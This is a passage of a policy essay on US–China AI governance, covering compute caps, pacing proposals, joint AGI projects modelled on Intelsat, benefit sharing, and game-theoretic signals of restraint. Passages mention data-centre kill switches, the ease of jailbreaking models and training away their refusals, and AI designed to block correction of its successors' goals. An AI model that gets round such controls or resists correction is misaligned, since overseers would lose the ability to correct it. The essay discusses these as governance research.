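Hardware could also enforce a limit without waiting for governments to respond to a breach. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider chips with built-in controls that states could adapt to new agreements. A "balance of power guarantee" would keep any state from getting too far ahead. For example, a country's chips might block a training job that exceeded its agreed share. A "sovereignty guarantee" would instead protect other states' independence even if one country got ahead.

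Aarne and Petrie call both ideas radical and speculative. They think that some balance-of-power guarantees would be relatively feasible and more likely to satisfy every state, but that a country that expected to lead would have to give up a great deal. That country might prefer to develop sovereignty guarantees and keep its lead. This is a serious problem for the proposal, because a balance between the United States and China needs the consent of whichever country expects to lead.

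The companion paper *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) acknowledges significant technical challenges but expects even a partial version of the guarantees to be useful. Such a version might help governments check compliance with a cap, but they could rely on it to maintain a balance only if it covered nearly all the relevant chips and neither side could disable it.

### Slowing down without stopping

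In July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including some chief executives, signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to control the pace of automated AI development. The signatories want the option of slowing down later. The letter doesn't ask for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes, and Fortune (2026) describes its wording as careful and slightly vague.

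Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a three-step plan that September. Companies would first give independent evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, their governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei hoped to gain "an extra year or two" for safety research before AI became critically dangerous.

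He was more specific two months later in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which suggests legislation that would include speed limits on self-improving AI. One possibility is a wait of 60 to 90 days before developers could use a powerful new model to build its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). The more automated research shortened building times, the more this wait would slow progress. If a new generation took four months to build, a 60-day wait would reduce the pace from three generations a year to two. If AI cut the building time to one month, the same wait would reduce the pace from twelve generations a year to four.

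However, counting days doesn't limit how much better each generation is. According to Zvi in *AI #196*, OpenAI has proposed pacing by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Such a limit would account for better algorithms as well as more compute. But developers also improve models in later stages of training, so a model could stay within the limit and still become much more capable.

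Pacing could ease the commitment problem if it slowed both countries. A slower fall in the declining state's odds leaves more room for a deal, as in the earlier six-step example, but that state still ends up with the same small share. Amodei wants the United States to keep its lead and its chip export controls, so his plan might give China more time to respond to American progress without changing what it expects to lose.

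### How Washington has responded

Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the call for a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". His administration has accepted some of the less demanding steps. Amodei notes that a White House accord with AI companies supports measures similar to the independent evaluators he proposes. Trump has since promised "joint guardrails" with China, but without details.

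The government had also intervened over particular models before the letter appeared. Fortune reports that Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found similar capabilities. These measures restricted who could use the models but did not stop the companies from developing better ones.

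Congress may be more willing to set limits. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. Trump could veto any such bill, and overriding him would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, says the Democrats won 56 Senate seats and at least 250 House seats in the 2026 elections, so they would need substantial Republican support. He expects narrower measures, including stronger export controls, to pass more easily. An American law would still leave China free to continue unless it agreed to similar limits.

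### Objections from both sides

China's main objection is that limits would preserve the American lead. Alberto reports that the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI and protect an American monopoly. Some people in the United States have similar suspicions. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race when its chief executive called for a slower one. Amodei can reply that Anthropic has held itself back too, including by delaying work on its next model for at least six weeks. This may answer the charge of hypocrisy, but it doesn't address China's objection, because the plan would still keep China behind.

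Americans have the opposite complaint about the draft agreement, and Scher and colleagues admit that it would give up the American technological lead. China could train models up to the same limit as the United States and would have an equal veto. But the draft doesn't give both countries the same number of chips, so the United States could still run more copies of its models, and those models would be better at first. The two countries could then compete over the number of copies, much as naval powers moved from competing over battleships to competing over cruisers. A fairer agreement might also limit chips for running AI, but the United States would have to give up more and would be less likely to sign.

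Limits might also let a country that cheats in secret get ahead of those that comply, as pessimists about verification fear. Scher and colleagues reply that the chips needed for frontier training are hard to hide. They concede that leaders might one day have to weigh the danger of a secret project against the danger of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. Their reply also becomes less convincing as algorithms improve, because a secret project would then need fewer chips.

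The last major objection is that limits would delay benefits. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, a halt lasting decades could lead to many preventable deaths. The draft's exceptions for medical AI would prevent some of these deaths, but general-purpose systems might make discoveries that narrower ones would miss. People who put the risk of extinction at 10 percent may still think the delay is worthwhile, but those who think, as Amodei does, that careful developers can make the risk very small will prefer to slow down rather than stop.

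Governments may be more willing to accept the delay if they know how it will end. Finke found that none of the earlier treaties he looked at, on nuclear weapons, biological weapons and the environment, specified when the whole agreement should end. He recommends setting limits for a fixed period and creating a new organisation at the start of it. When the period ends, the organisation would specify the conditions under which AI development could safely go ahead. A state could still leave in extraordinary circumstances after four months' notice, roughly the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre. In the earlier example, a state with 100,000 chips and two years of better algorithms needed only 26 days, so four months would be enough only if the state left its chips idle until the notice ran out.

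With a fixed end date, companies could prepare to expand as soon as the limits lapsed, and the country with more chips or better unused algorithms might suddenly pull ahead. Finke expects governments to raise the cap in gradual steps, which would give each side time to see how the other used the new allowance before agreeing to the next increase.

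## Would joint development or guaranteed benefits bind the leader?

Limits on AI leave each country with its own programme, so each still has to worry about what the other will do when the limits lapse. A joint project would merge the programmes. If the United States and China built and ran the most advanced systems together, neither would have a lead of its own to exploit.

Joint development works only if a partner gains little by seizing the project or leaving it. In the earlier example of cheating on an agreement, a state would break away if that gave it more than a 20 percent chance of a decisive lead. That chance depends more on what the state holds when it leaves than on who legally owns the project.

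Suppose training the next generation of AI would take a year on all the project's chips. Half of the chips are in the United States, and eight partners hold equal shares of the rest. If the project broke up, the United States could finish the training in two years. The eight partners could match that if they pooled their chips, but any one of them alone would need 16 years. The balance therefore depends on the eight staying together in a crisis. The American government could also take over commercial chips outside the project.

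### The atomic plans of 1946

The United States proposed a joint project for nuclear technology while it was the only country with the bomb. In March 1946, a State Department committee and its consultants, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, completed *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*. They thought inspections alone could not control national atomic programmes, so they wanted an international Atomic Development Authority to own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. Countries could still build power stations, using fuel that the consultants wrongly believed nobody could turn into a bomb.

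The Authority would spread its plants and stockpiles around the world to keep a "strategic balance". A government that seized the plants on its own soil would reveal its warlike intentions, and other countries would have plants they could use to respond. But the plants would also shorten the time each host country would need to build a bomb. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American proposal to the United Nations that June, estimated in *The Baruch Plan* (1946) that a country might need several years to make a bomb from scratch, but only 12 months if it seized a plant.

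The order of the steps was a more immediate problem. The committee reassured Americans that their existing facilities would stay in the United States during the transition, which would leave the country "in a favorable position" if the plan broke down. The Soviet Union had reason to fear that advantage. Baruch then made the terms harder for Moscow to accept by insisting that the United States would give up its bombs only after a system of controls and punishments was working, and that no country could use its Security Council veto to protect a violator.

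One of the first steps would be a survey of uranium supplies, including Soviet ones. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because Washington could get the information and then abandon the process at little loss. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, complained at the time that the Soviet Union's only two bargaining advantages were secrecy about its research and its uranium, and that the United States wanted it to give up both before deciding whether to continue.

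Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the reverse order. Countries would destroy all atomic weapons within three months of the treaty taking effect, the veto would remain, and each country would punish violations under its own laws. Each plan therefore required the other side to give up its main advantage first. In December, ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

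Smaller steps might have helped, such as the United States giving up a few bombs for each region that the Soviet Union opened to surveyors. But the United States could have built more bombs later, while the Soviet Union could not have taken back what the surveyors learned. The order of steps gave each side a good reason to refuse, but Zaidi and Dafoe think the talks would probably have failed anyway. Stalin was committed to building a bomb and opposed foreign inspections, and by mid-1946 the American government was negotiating mostly for propaganda.

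The transition to a joint AI project could be much faster, because a country can copy a model's weights to its partners without waiting years for new plants. But it can also secretly keep a copy of the weights, which it can't do with a bomb it hands over.

### What later ventures shared

The European Coal and Steel Community grew out of a fear of German recovery. In 1950, the French foreign minister Robert Schuman proposed placing French and German coal and steel production under a common High Authority to make war between the two countries "materially impossible". Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg also joined, and the Community started work in 1952.

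The High Authority could tax production, fine companies and break up cartels, but companies still owned the mines and steelworks, so a German government that left the Community would have kept its whole steel industry. Member governments could also block the High Authority, as they did in 1959 when they refused to let it declare a crisis in the coal industry and limit production. In the early years, Allied troops in West Germany probably reassured France more than the Community did, while the Community gave French and German companies a growing interest in a shared market.

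Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites, is a better example of a leading state sharing a technology it could have kept to itself. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States was so far ahead that its European allies couldn't credibly threaten to build a rival system. Washington shared the technology anyway, largely to win over developing countries during the Cold War.

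The 1964 Intelsat agreement gave the United States 60.1 percent of the votes and guaranteed that its share would never fall below 50.5 percent. Important decisions also needed 12.5 percent from other members, so the United States had to win some European support. In return for accepting American control, the allies got free access to Intelsat's inventions and a promise to renegotiate. The United States kept that promise, and the permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40 percent.

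The promise was easier to keep because everyone expected the American lead to shrink, which would strengthen the Europeans' position in the later talks. A country whose lead in AI was growing would have less reason to give up control later. Intelsat also left out the most sensitive uses, since armed forces built their own satellite systems.

Urenco shares a technology with more obvious military value. In 1970, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed to enrich uranium together using centrifuges, which can produce reactor fuel or material for bombs. Each country has a plant, but the three governments decide jointly whether to export the technology. Urenco later opened a plant in New Mexico and kept the workings of its centrifuges largely secret from its American hosts. A similar arrangement could let a country host AI chips without learning how the models on them work.

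Urenco was less successful at controlling what its workers learned. In the 1970s, A. Q. Khan, a metallurgist working for a Dutch contractor, took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan, which used them in its nuclear weapons programme.

CERN, the physics laboratory that European governments founded near Geneva in 1954, avoids this danger by doing no military work and publishing its results. Its members share the cost of particle accelerators that few of them could afford alone. CERN shows that countries can run an expensive laboratory together for decades, but it provides little evidence about commitment problems because no country could use a particle accelerator to dominate a neighbour.

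| Venture | What members shared | What states or companies kept | What a member would have after leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Development Authority (proposed) | Uranium, dangerous plants, weapons research | Power stations and small reactors | Any plants it could seize |
| Coal and Steel Community | A market and its regulator | Mines, steelworks, armies | Its whole industry |
| Intelsat | Satellites and inventions | Ground stations, military satellites | The inventions, but not the network |
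| Urenco | Centrifuge technology and a company | Plants on national soil, under joint rules | Any plants it could seize, and its workers' knowledge |
| CERN | Accelerators and research | Weapons and national laboratories | The published results |

### An "Intelsat for AGI"

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the most detailed recent design for AI, adapts the Intelsat model. It suggests nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Forethought, a research organisation, calls the proposal tentative and expects many of its details to be wrong.

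The United States would have 52 percent of the votes, enough to decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The United States would therefore have to persuade at least five of the other eight founders.

Several safeguards are meant to stop the United States from taking over the project once it has built AGI. Half of the project's chips would be in other founding countries, and the leaders of all the founding countries would have access to switches that shut down the data centres. If the technology allowed it, the project would also encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders, and unlocking them would require six founders to agree.

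These safeguards would help most against a government that hesitated to use force, because a host country's troops could occupy a data centre and disconnect its switch. If any founder could use the switch alone, one could shut down the project to win an unrelated dispute. Requiring several founders to agree would prevent this but give the host more time to act.

Dividing the weights protects them in storage, but the chips have to decrypt a model to run it. Whoever controlled the building might be able to copy the model while it was decrypted, and chip security has a poor record. The rule could also worry the US government because, if it were the only condition, six of the other founders could unlock the weights without American consent.

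Outsiders could also steal the model weights. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a RAND finding that companies may be unable to protect their weights from determined states without government help. A joint project could get that help from all its members, but it would also have more sites and staff to protect.

The project would hire existing companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop the AI. Most of the people who knew how to build it would probably work for American companies, so if the project broke up, they could start again at home. Mixing nationalities would spread this knowledge more evenly, but it would also enable more countries to start a rival project.

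Members would also have to stop training other models with more than 10²⁷ operations unless the project approved. This threshold is a thousand times the main limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues, and enforcing it would need the same kind of verification. Without the ban, a member could learn from the joint project while building a better model for itself.

The allies' best source of influence is the supply chain. Advanced chip factories still need machines made by the Dutch company ASML, so the Netherlands could threaten to withhold them. But Forethought's Intelsat study accepts that the United States would need its allies less once it had a domestic industry or enough chips. The allies therefore have their own commitment problem, and would need to secure safeguards while Washington still depended on them. The study leaves open whether anyone could enforce the agreement after one member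 gained a decisive strategic advantage.

### Would China be inside?

Forethought would invite China to join the project, but not as a founder, because it presumes the United States would refuse to include China as one. China would have to stop its own frontier training and accept a minority stake, with the United States holding the majority. The project would also fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, partly to get decisively ahead of competitors.

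This could protect American allies from the United States but worsen China's position. If China stayed out, it would face a richer, more united rival with a larger expected lead. Forethought acknowledges that excluding China could lead to racing or conflict, but thinks a smaller group of democracies is more feasible and less likely to misuse its power.

Other proposals differ mainly in whether they would control AI development or only share its costs and benefits. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes giving one international body a monopoly on developing advanced AI. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes a partnership of "bridge powers", capable countries other than the two leaders, and cites CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*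 proposes leaving development to companies but encouraging people around the world to own shares in them.

OpenAI has supported a US-led global body that would include China, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026). But the body would coordinate safety, standards and oversight, so the two countries would still develop AI separately.

| Proposal | Who would control the most advanced AI? | China's place |
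|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | One international consortium | Needed, because the monopoly is worldwide |
| Intelsat for AGI | Nine founders, with an American majority | Invited, but not as a founder |
| Bridge-power partnership | Members would control only their own project | Outside |
| Open global investment | Companies, under government rules | Could benefit through shareholdings |
| Body backed by OpenAI | Existing developers, under shared standards | Member |

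To solve the commitment problem between the United States and China, a joint project would need to include both countries and prevent either from taking it over. Both already belong to ITER, an experimental fusion reactor project in France. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* notes that ITER's members also include Russia, India and the European Union, and that many decisions must be unanimous. But fusion is still far from commercial use, and a country that left ITER would gain no power over the others.

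A narrower project might be easier to agree on. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a "CERN for AI Safety" that would study how to understand and control AI systems. American and Chinese researchers could work together there without sharing their countries' best models. This could reduce the risk of losing control of AI, but the leading country would keep its lead.

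### Paying the country that falls behind

If countries won't share the technology, the leader could promise to share what it earns. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) distinguish three approaches: sharing resources such as compute, giving access to AI systems, and transferring money, which could include shares in AI companies. They think benefits could encourage countries to join international agreements if countries had to follow safety rules to receive them.

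A promise to share benefits later has the usual commitment problem, because the leader will be strong enough to refuse when the benefits are due. The leader could also use the benefits to demand concessions, and Dennis and colleagues list coercion among the dangers of benefit sharing. If a country came to rely on American models for its hospitals and factories, the US government could threaten to cut off access.

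An asset transferred before the power shift is more reliable, provided the leader can't easily take it back. In the basic example, the declining state will accept peace if it can count on about a third of the stake in every later period, but its rival will leave it only a tenth. An asset transferred now could make up the difference for as long as the state kept it. If the state had a 10 percent chance of losing the asset in each later period, the asset would have to raise the state's share to about 59 percent. At a 20 percent risk, it would have to raise the share to about 92 percent, and above about 22 percent, even the whole stake would not be enough.

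Foreign investors' shares in an AI company would be hard to protect if the company and the courts were in the leading country. Its government could seize the shares or tax away the profits. Wide ownership might discourage this, because weakening property rights could also hurt the country's own investors, but a government can single out foreigners. In 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves without freezing other countries' reserves.

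Data centres in the receiving country would be safer than a promise. After a quarrel, that country would still have the buildings, the chips and any weights stored there. But it would fall behind if it couldn't buy replacements. If it had a fifth of the leader's compute and the leader then quadrupled its own, the country would be left with a twentieth of the leader's total. The leader might also insist on chips that it could disable remotely, in which case the country would still depend largely on the leader keeping its word.

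The benefits that are hardest to take back are often the ones that give the recipient power. Chips and model weights would let a declining state develop its own AI, which would provide income and make the shift in power smaller, but they could also help it build weapons or overtake the country that supplied them. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) raises this problem for an international body that would spread access to advanced AI. The body would have to share technology powerful enough to improve international stability while preventing dangerous systems from spreading.

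### When the fear is for survival

Forethought's Intelsat study argues that enormous gains should make agreement easier, because even a small share would be worth a lot. If AI made the world economy a hundred times larger, 1 percent of it would equal everything the world produces today. This argument is strong if governments mainly want wealth, but much weaker if they fear what a rival could do with the other 99 percent.

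The proposed Intelsat for AGI would set aside 10 percent of its equity for countries that followed the rules, with half split equally among them and half divided by population. If every country qualified, China would receive about 0.9 percent of the total, compared with 52 percent for the United States. China could buy more, but only from the 23 percent on sale to new members. Even if a stake of that size were very profitable, it would do little to stop the United States from becoming far more powerful.

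Guaranteed payments are also worth less to a government that might not survive to receive them. If Chinese leaders thought an American AI monopoly would give them a 50 percent chance of losing power, they would value any later payments at about half their amount. Larger payments would not reduce the danger unless they could be spent on defences that still worked. If Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence would survive advanced AI, this fear should be less severe, and guaranteed benefits could settle more of the remaining disputes.

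Forethought warns that the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government, and argues that outsiders would need major benefits and credible reassurance about their sovereignty. Its Intelsat proposal offers countries that stay out but follow the rules a commitment not to use AI to violate their sovereignty. But only the founders would have access to the switches that could shut the project down. If the United States broke the commitment, China would have to rely on countries like Canada and the Netherlands to stop it.

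## What could a leading state do to make its restraint believable?

A state that expects to pull ahead in AI could also try to bind itself, without waiting for a treaty or a joint project. Patell and Guest ask how the United States might convince its rivals that it would not threaten their survival even if it could. They call such a threat "trampling". Their strategy is meant to make a decisive advantage tolerable to rivals if the United States gains one, whereas caps and joint projects are meant to prevent any one state from gaining it.

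Two difficulties recur in their analysis. First, the gains from using a decisive advantage could far outweigh any sacrifice the United States could make today. Second, intentions change. A new president may want different things, and the same officials may start to want dominance once it is within reach. Nobody in government has ever held that much power, so a rival can't learn from officials' careers how they would use it.

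### Four ways to pay for credibility

Promising restraint is easy, so a hostile state will do it too. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can make their promises more credible. They can tie their hands, by creating a penalty they will suffer only if they break their word, such as the anger of their own voters. Or they can sink costs, by spending money now that they won't get back whatever they do later, as when they mobilise troops in a crisis.

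Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, pointed out that these are two of four mechanisms, which differ in whether the cost falls now or later and whether it depends on what the state does next. Instalment costs fall later, whatever the state does. If the United States builds a nuclear base abroad to show that it will defend an ally, the construction is a sunk cost and the upkeep is an instalment cost. Reducible costs fall now, but the state can recover some of them by keeping its word. A government that builds bomb shelters gets some value back if war comes, so the shelters make its threat to fight more believable. To show restraint, a state would instead need to spend money that it could recover by not attacking.

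In December 2017, Quek tested all four kinds of cost on 1,707 American adults, who read about a country threatening war over territory. Every kind made the threat more believable when the cost was high, but only reducible costs did so when the cost was low. This is limited evidence about restraint, because the country was making a threat and the people judging it had nothing to lose.

Promises of restraint may be harder to make believable than threats. Yoder cites experiments in which voters punished leaders less for breaking assurances than for backing down from threats, or didn't punish them at all. A 2025 survey experiment by Takei, which Patell and Guest cite, found that the risk of reputational damage can make assurances credible. But a country that could dominate the world might care little about its reputation abroad.

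Imbrie, Daniels and Toner applied the same four kinds of cost to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. One of their examples is Anthropic, which held back its chatbot Claude until another company had released a similar product. Giving up an early lead is some evidence that Anthropic took the dangers of a race seriously at the time. But a company's sacrifice of some early revenue is little evidence of what a government would do with a decisive advantage.

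### Why an aggressive state would pay too

Patell and Guest use a simple game to compare the four kinds of cost. The leading state is either restrained or aggressive, and only it knows which. It sends a signal, and its rival then decides whether to start a preventive war. If the rival waits, the leader gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to use it.

Suppose peace is worth 0 to each side and war is worth −10. Dominating its rival would be worth 100 to an aggressive leading state and 0 to a restrained one.

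If an aggressive leader would gain 100 from dominating its rival, committing to a penalty of 50 for doing so won't stop it, because it would still come out 50 ahead. The penalty works only if it is at least 100. Both aggressive and non-aggressive leaders would accept a penalty that large, because it prevents a war and they never incur it. The rival therefore can't infer the leader's aims from its acceptance, but it doesn't need to, because neither kind of leader would then choose to dominate.

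A sunk cost is less effective. An aggressive leader that pays 50 now and dominates later also nets 50. Requiring a larger payment doesn't help, because an aggressive leader will match any payment that a restrained one is willing to make. A restrained leader would pay at most 10 to avoid losing 10 in a war, while an aggressive one would pay up to 110, because waiting turns a loss of 10 into a gain of 100.

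The next table shows why the timing and conditions of a cost matter. In its example, an aggressive leader has accepted a cost of 120, which is more than dominance is worth.

| Kind of cost | Payoff from dominating | Payoff from holding back | What the leader does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | −20 | 0 | Holds back |
| Sunk | −20 | −120 | Dominates |
| Instalment | −20 | −120 | Dominates |
| Reducible, with a full refund for restraint | −20 | 0 | Holds back |

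Sunk and instalment costs don't change the leader's later choice, because it loses the 120 whatever it chooses. They could help with an information problem if only restrained states were willing to bear them, but they do nothing about the commitment problem.

Patell and Guest find one case in which the choice of signal would reveal the leader's aims. An aggressive leader might believe that unless it dominated, its rival would catch up and cause it more than 10 units of harm. It would then rather fight now than accept a penalty of 110 or more. The rival would learn from this refusal that the leader was aggressive, but the two would still go to war.

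### When the leader's aims can change

If a rival would lose 100 units of value by being dominated and 10 by going to war, it will risk waiting only if it thinks the chance of domination is 10 percent or less. The leader's good intentions today aren't enough if they might not last. If the leader had a 5 percent chance of turning aggressive each year, the total risk would pass 10 percent in the third year.

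Patell and Guest argue that a tied-hands promise, which is backed by a penalty for breaking it, can fail if the leader becomes more aggressive after making it. A penalty that would deter an already aggressive leader should also deter one who becomes aggressive later, but a later leader may value dominance more than anyone allowed for when setting the penalty. A large enough penalty would deter both, but nobody knows how large it would have to be.

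### Kydd's more hopeful theory

Kydd (2000) concluded in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* that trustworthy states can reassure each other with costly signals if they are more willing than untrustworthy states to take risks for the sake of cooperation. This holds even when the states begin with very little trust.

*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) models the dilemma as a game with two rounds, with lower stakes in the first. A friendly state gets 2 if both states cooperate and 1 if it exploits the other's cooperation, while a hostile state gets 1 and 2 respectively. Either type loses 1 if it cooperates alone and gets 0 if neither state cooperates.

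Let t be the chance that the other state is friendly, and let α be the size of the first round's stakes relative to the second's. When t is below one half, these payoffs imply that cooperation in the first round is a fully reliable sign of friendliness if

2t ≤ α ≤ 2t/(1 − 2t).

If there is a 20 percent chance that the other state is friendly, the early stakes have to be between 40 and about 67 percent of the later ones. If they are smaller, a hostile state will cooperate at first to set up a bigger betrayal, and if they are larger, a friendly state won't take the risk. If the chance is 10 percent, the range is only 20 to 25 percent, but some range always exists.

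The two models differ in what a hostile state gives up by behaving well at the start. In Kydd's theory, it gives up something it could take immediately. In the game about AI, it has nothing to take until it gains the decisive advantage, so it gives up only what the signal requires. The same thing happens in Kydd's model if the early stakes are tiny. If they are worth only 1 percent of the later ones and trust is at 20 percent, a hostile state will cooperate first, because it gives up almost nothing for a one-in-five chance at the larger gain.

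People may also respond to signals less than the theory predicts. When Yoder and Haynes had volunteers play the game in a laboratory, moderate stakes worked best, as Kydd expected. But pairs of friendly players still often failed to cooperate, and low initial trust made cooperation less likely.

Kydd's theory would apply better if AI added to a country's power in many steps, as Mazarr expects. He suggests that the United States show restraint in how it uses each new AI-based capability, so that it doesn't seem to be trying to subjugate others. If each capability were valuable, passing up chances to exploit it would be more convincing than a promise about some final breakthrough. But the rival would have to know that the United States had the chance, so leaving a secret cyberweapon unused wouldn't reassure it.

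Yoder notes that cutting forces or passing up easy gains can also leave a peaceful state exposed to other enemies. Such a state may therefore send only weak signals of restraint, which a hostile state can copy more easily. Threats have an advantage over restraint because the weapons a state buys to show its resolve also help it if it has to fight.

### Diplomacy, appointments and war powers

Patell and Guest first propose measures that need no new technology. Regular talks would give rivals some evidence of American priorities and let Washington find out whether rivals believed its assurances before they decided to attack. The president could also appoint officials with a record of respecting other countries' sovereignty. Both measures mainly reassure rivals about present intentions, because the next president can replace the officials and change the policy.

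Congress could make it harder for a president to attack alone. The War Powers Resolution already requires the president to report the use of force within 48 hours and end hostilities within 60 days unless Congress approves them. But the Obama administration argued that its 2011 air campaign in Libya didn't amount to "hostilities", and the Trump administration said that its 2018 strikes on Syria were too limited to count as war under the Constitution.

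AI could create further gaps in the law. A bill introduced in 2014 would have required consultation with Congress about combat by members of the armed forces that the president expected to last more than a week. An attack by autonomous systems might involve no soldiers and last only a few hours, so a requirement like this might not apply. Covert action is another gap, because in extraordinary circumstances the president can limit notice of an operation to eight senior members of Congress and can keep renewing that restriction.

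Patell and Guest would narrow these exceptions and tighten oversight of the Pentagon's most secret weapons programmes. These rules would be a form of tying hands, because a president who ignored them would face a fight with Congress. But a Congress that wanted dominance could approve an attack. Announcing special rules for AI-designed weapons could also convince rivals that such weapons were nearly ready.

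### Building restraint into the AI

Patell and Guest suggest adding respect for other countries' sovereignty to model specifications, the documents developers publish to describe how they intend an AI system to behave. The rule would have to cover private companies as well as the government. According to a 2025 study by Xiao that they quote, Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's capabilities as an extension of American state power.

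The United States could publish a rule that American AI systems must not help attack another country. The rule would be a modest signal of restraint even if engineers could remove it. If every American system reliably followed it, the rule would be a foreclosure guarantee, which makes a hostile act impossible or very hard instead of just giving the leader more to lose. The leader's potential gains from an attack would then matter much less, because it could not easily attack.

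Nobody can build such a guarantee today. Users regularly get models to do things their developers forbade, and anyone who has a model's weights can cheaply train away its refusals. The United States would have to convince rivals that its known models were safe and that it had no secret ones, and current verification methods don't make that possible. Hardware-enabled guarantees might eventually block certain capabilities, but even a model that helps only with ordinary science could lead to discoveries that the armed forces turn into weapons.

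The guarantee would also have to carry over to the next generation of AI. Patell and Guest consider systems that would help build a successor only if the successor kept the same rule. But safety researchers want people to be able to correct an AI's goals, and this design would deliberately prevent one kind of correction. A government could also use the same method to lock in bad rules.

### Hostages, locked weapons and automatic penalties

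The United States could also hand over something valuable that it would lose if it attacked. This is a reducible cost, and Patell and Guest compare it to money in escrow, which an independent third party holds until both sides have kept their bargain. If the United States got the money back on a fixed date, it could wait until then and attack. Patell and Guest therefore prefer computer chips, which could stay abroad indefinitely while Americans used them remotely. The host country could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its word.

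In the game, the hostage has to be worth at least 100. If an aggressive leader had an even chance of taking it back by force, the hostage would have to be worth 200. The holder could reduce this danger by destroying the chips at the first sign of an attack, since the United States would then have to strike two targets at once. The chips might also lose their value as a hostage if the United States built many more at home. Patell and Guest suggest adding to the hostage as the American economy grows, though this would depend on the leader continuing to hand over assets as it became stronger. They also mention historical treasures, which AI could not make more plentiful, but a government willing to conquer a rival would probably accept losing them.

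A leading state could also build weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. The engineer Eric Drexler described such "active shields" in 1987. They would have to make up most of the American arsenal, because rivals would otherwise fear the remaining weapons. The United States might also fool the weapons' sensors with a fake attack to unlock them, and a rival might hide a real attack from the sensors to keep the weapons locked.

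A geographical limit is simpler, because the weapon only has to detect its location. Patell and Guest give the example of a Minuteman nuclear missile that disables itself on entering a rival's airspace. But a missile that could never enter Russia or China could not retaliate against them, so the United States would lose part of its deterrent. A geographical limit suits weapons with only a local defensive role.

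The United States could set up automatic penalties that would damage its own assets if it struck first, such as a switch that cuts power to its military data centres. A rival could then try to trigger the switch by faking evidence of an American attack. An override would protect against this, but the American government could also use it to escape the penalty for a real attack.

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran included a penalty that would take effect by default. After a complaint of serious non-compliance, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. The sanctions returned under this rule in September 2025. The agreement shows that governments will sometimes accept such a penalty, but this one relied on other countries being strong enough to enforce the sanctions against Iran.

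Patell and Guest think several measures together might succeed where each would fail alone. This is most plausible when different people control them. If one president could rewrite the model specifications, replace the officials and override the switch, the three measures would amount to a single obstacle. Putting chips under another country's control would add more, but the United States is least likely to accept such measures. Patell and Guest consider it very unlikely today that Washington would give up so much sovereignty, and far from obvious that it should.

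### How much reassurance does an unsure rival need?

In the game, the leader is certain to gain a decisive advantage, but Patell and Guest base most of their hope on rivals being unsure of this. With the same numbers, a rival that is certain of the American advantage will wait only if it puts the chance of American aggression at 10 percent or less. A rival that thinks the advantage has a 50 percent chance of arriving will wait if it puts the chance of aggression at 20 percent or less. If this unsure rival starts at 30 percent, imperfect measures that halve its estimate to 15 percent would prevent war, but they would fail against a rival that was certain of the advantage.

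The rival may also expect to catch up later. If the American lead being temporary would reduce the rival's loss from 100 to 50, it could accept twice as much risk. Measures that weaken over time, such as chips held abroad, might then be enough. But a lead that let the United States sabotage every competitor might not be temporary.

Mazarr would reduce the danger in another way, by making countries harder to dominate. His "Resilient Equilibrium" combines pledges with resilience, including the ability to retaliate by many different means. His advice is for the United States, but in the game the rival's resilience makes American restraint easier to believe. If China's defences cut the value of dominating it from 100 to 20, a penalty of 20 would be enough. The United States would have to tolerate Chinese defences that also limited American influence in ordinary disputes, and it might find that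 harder than making a pledge.

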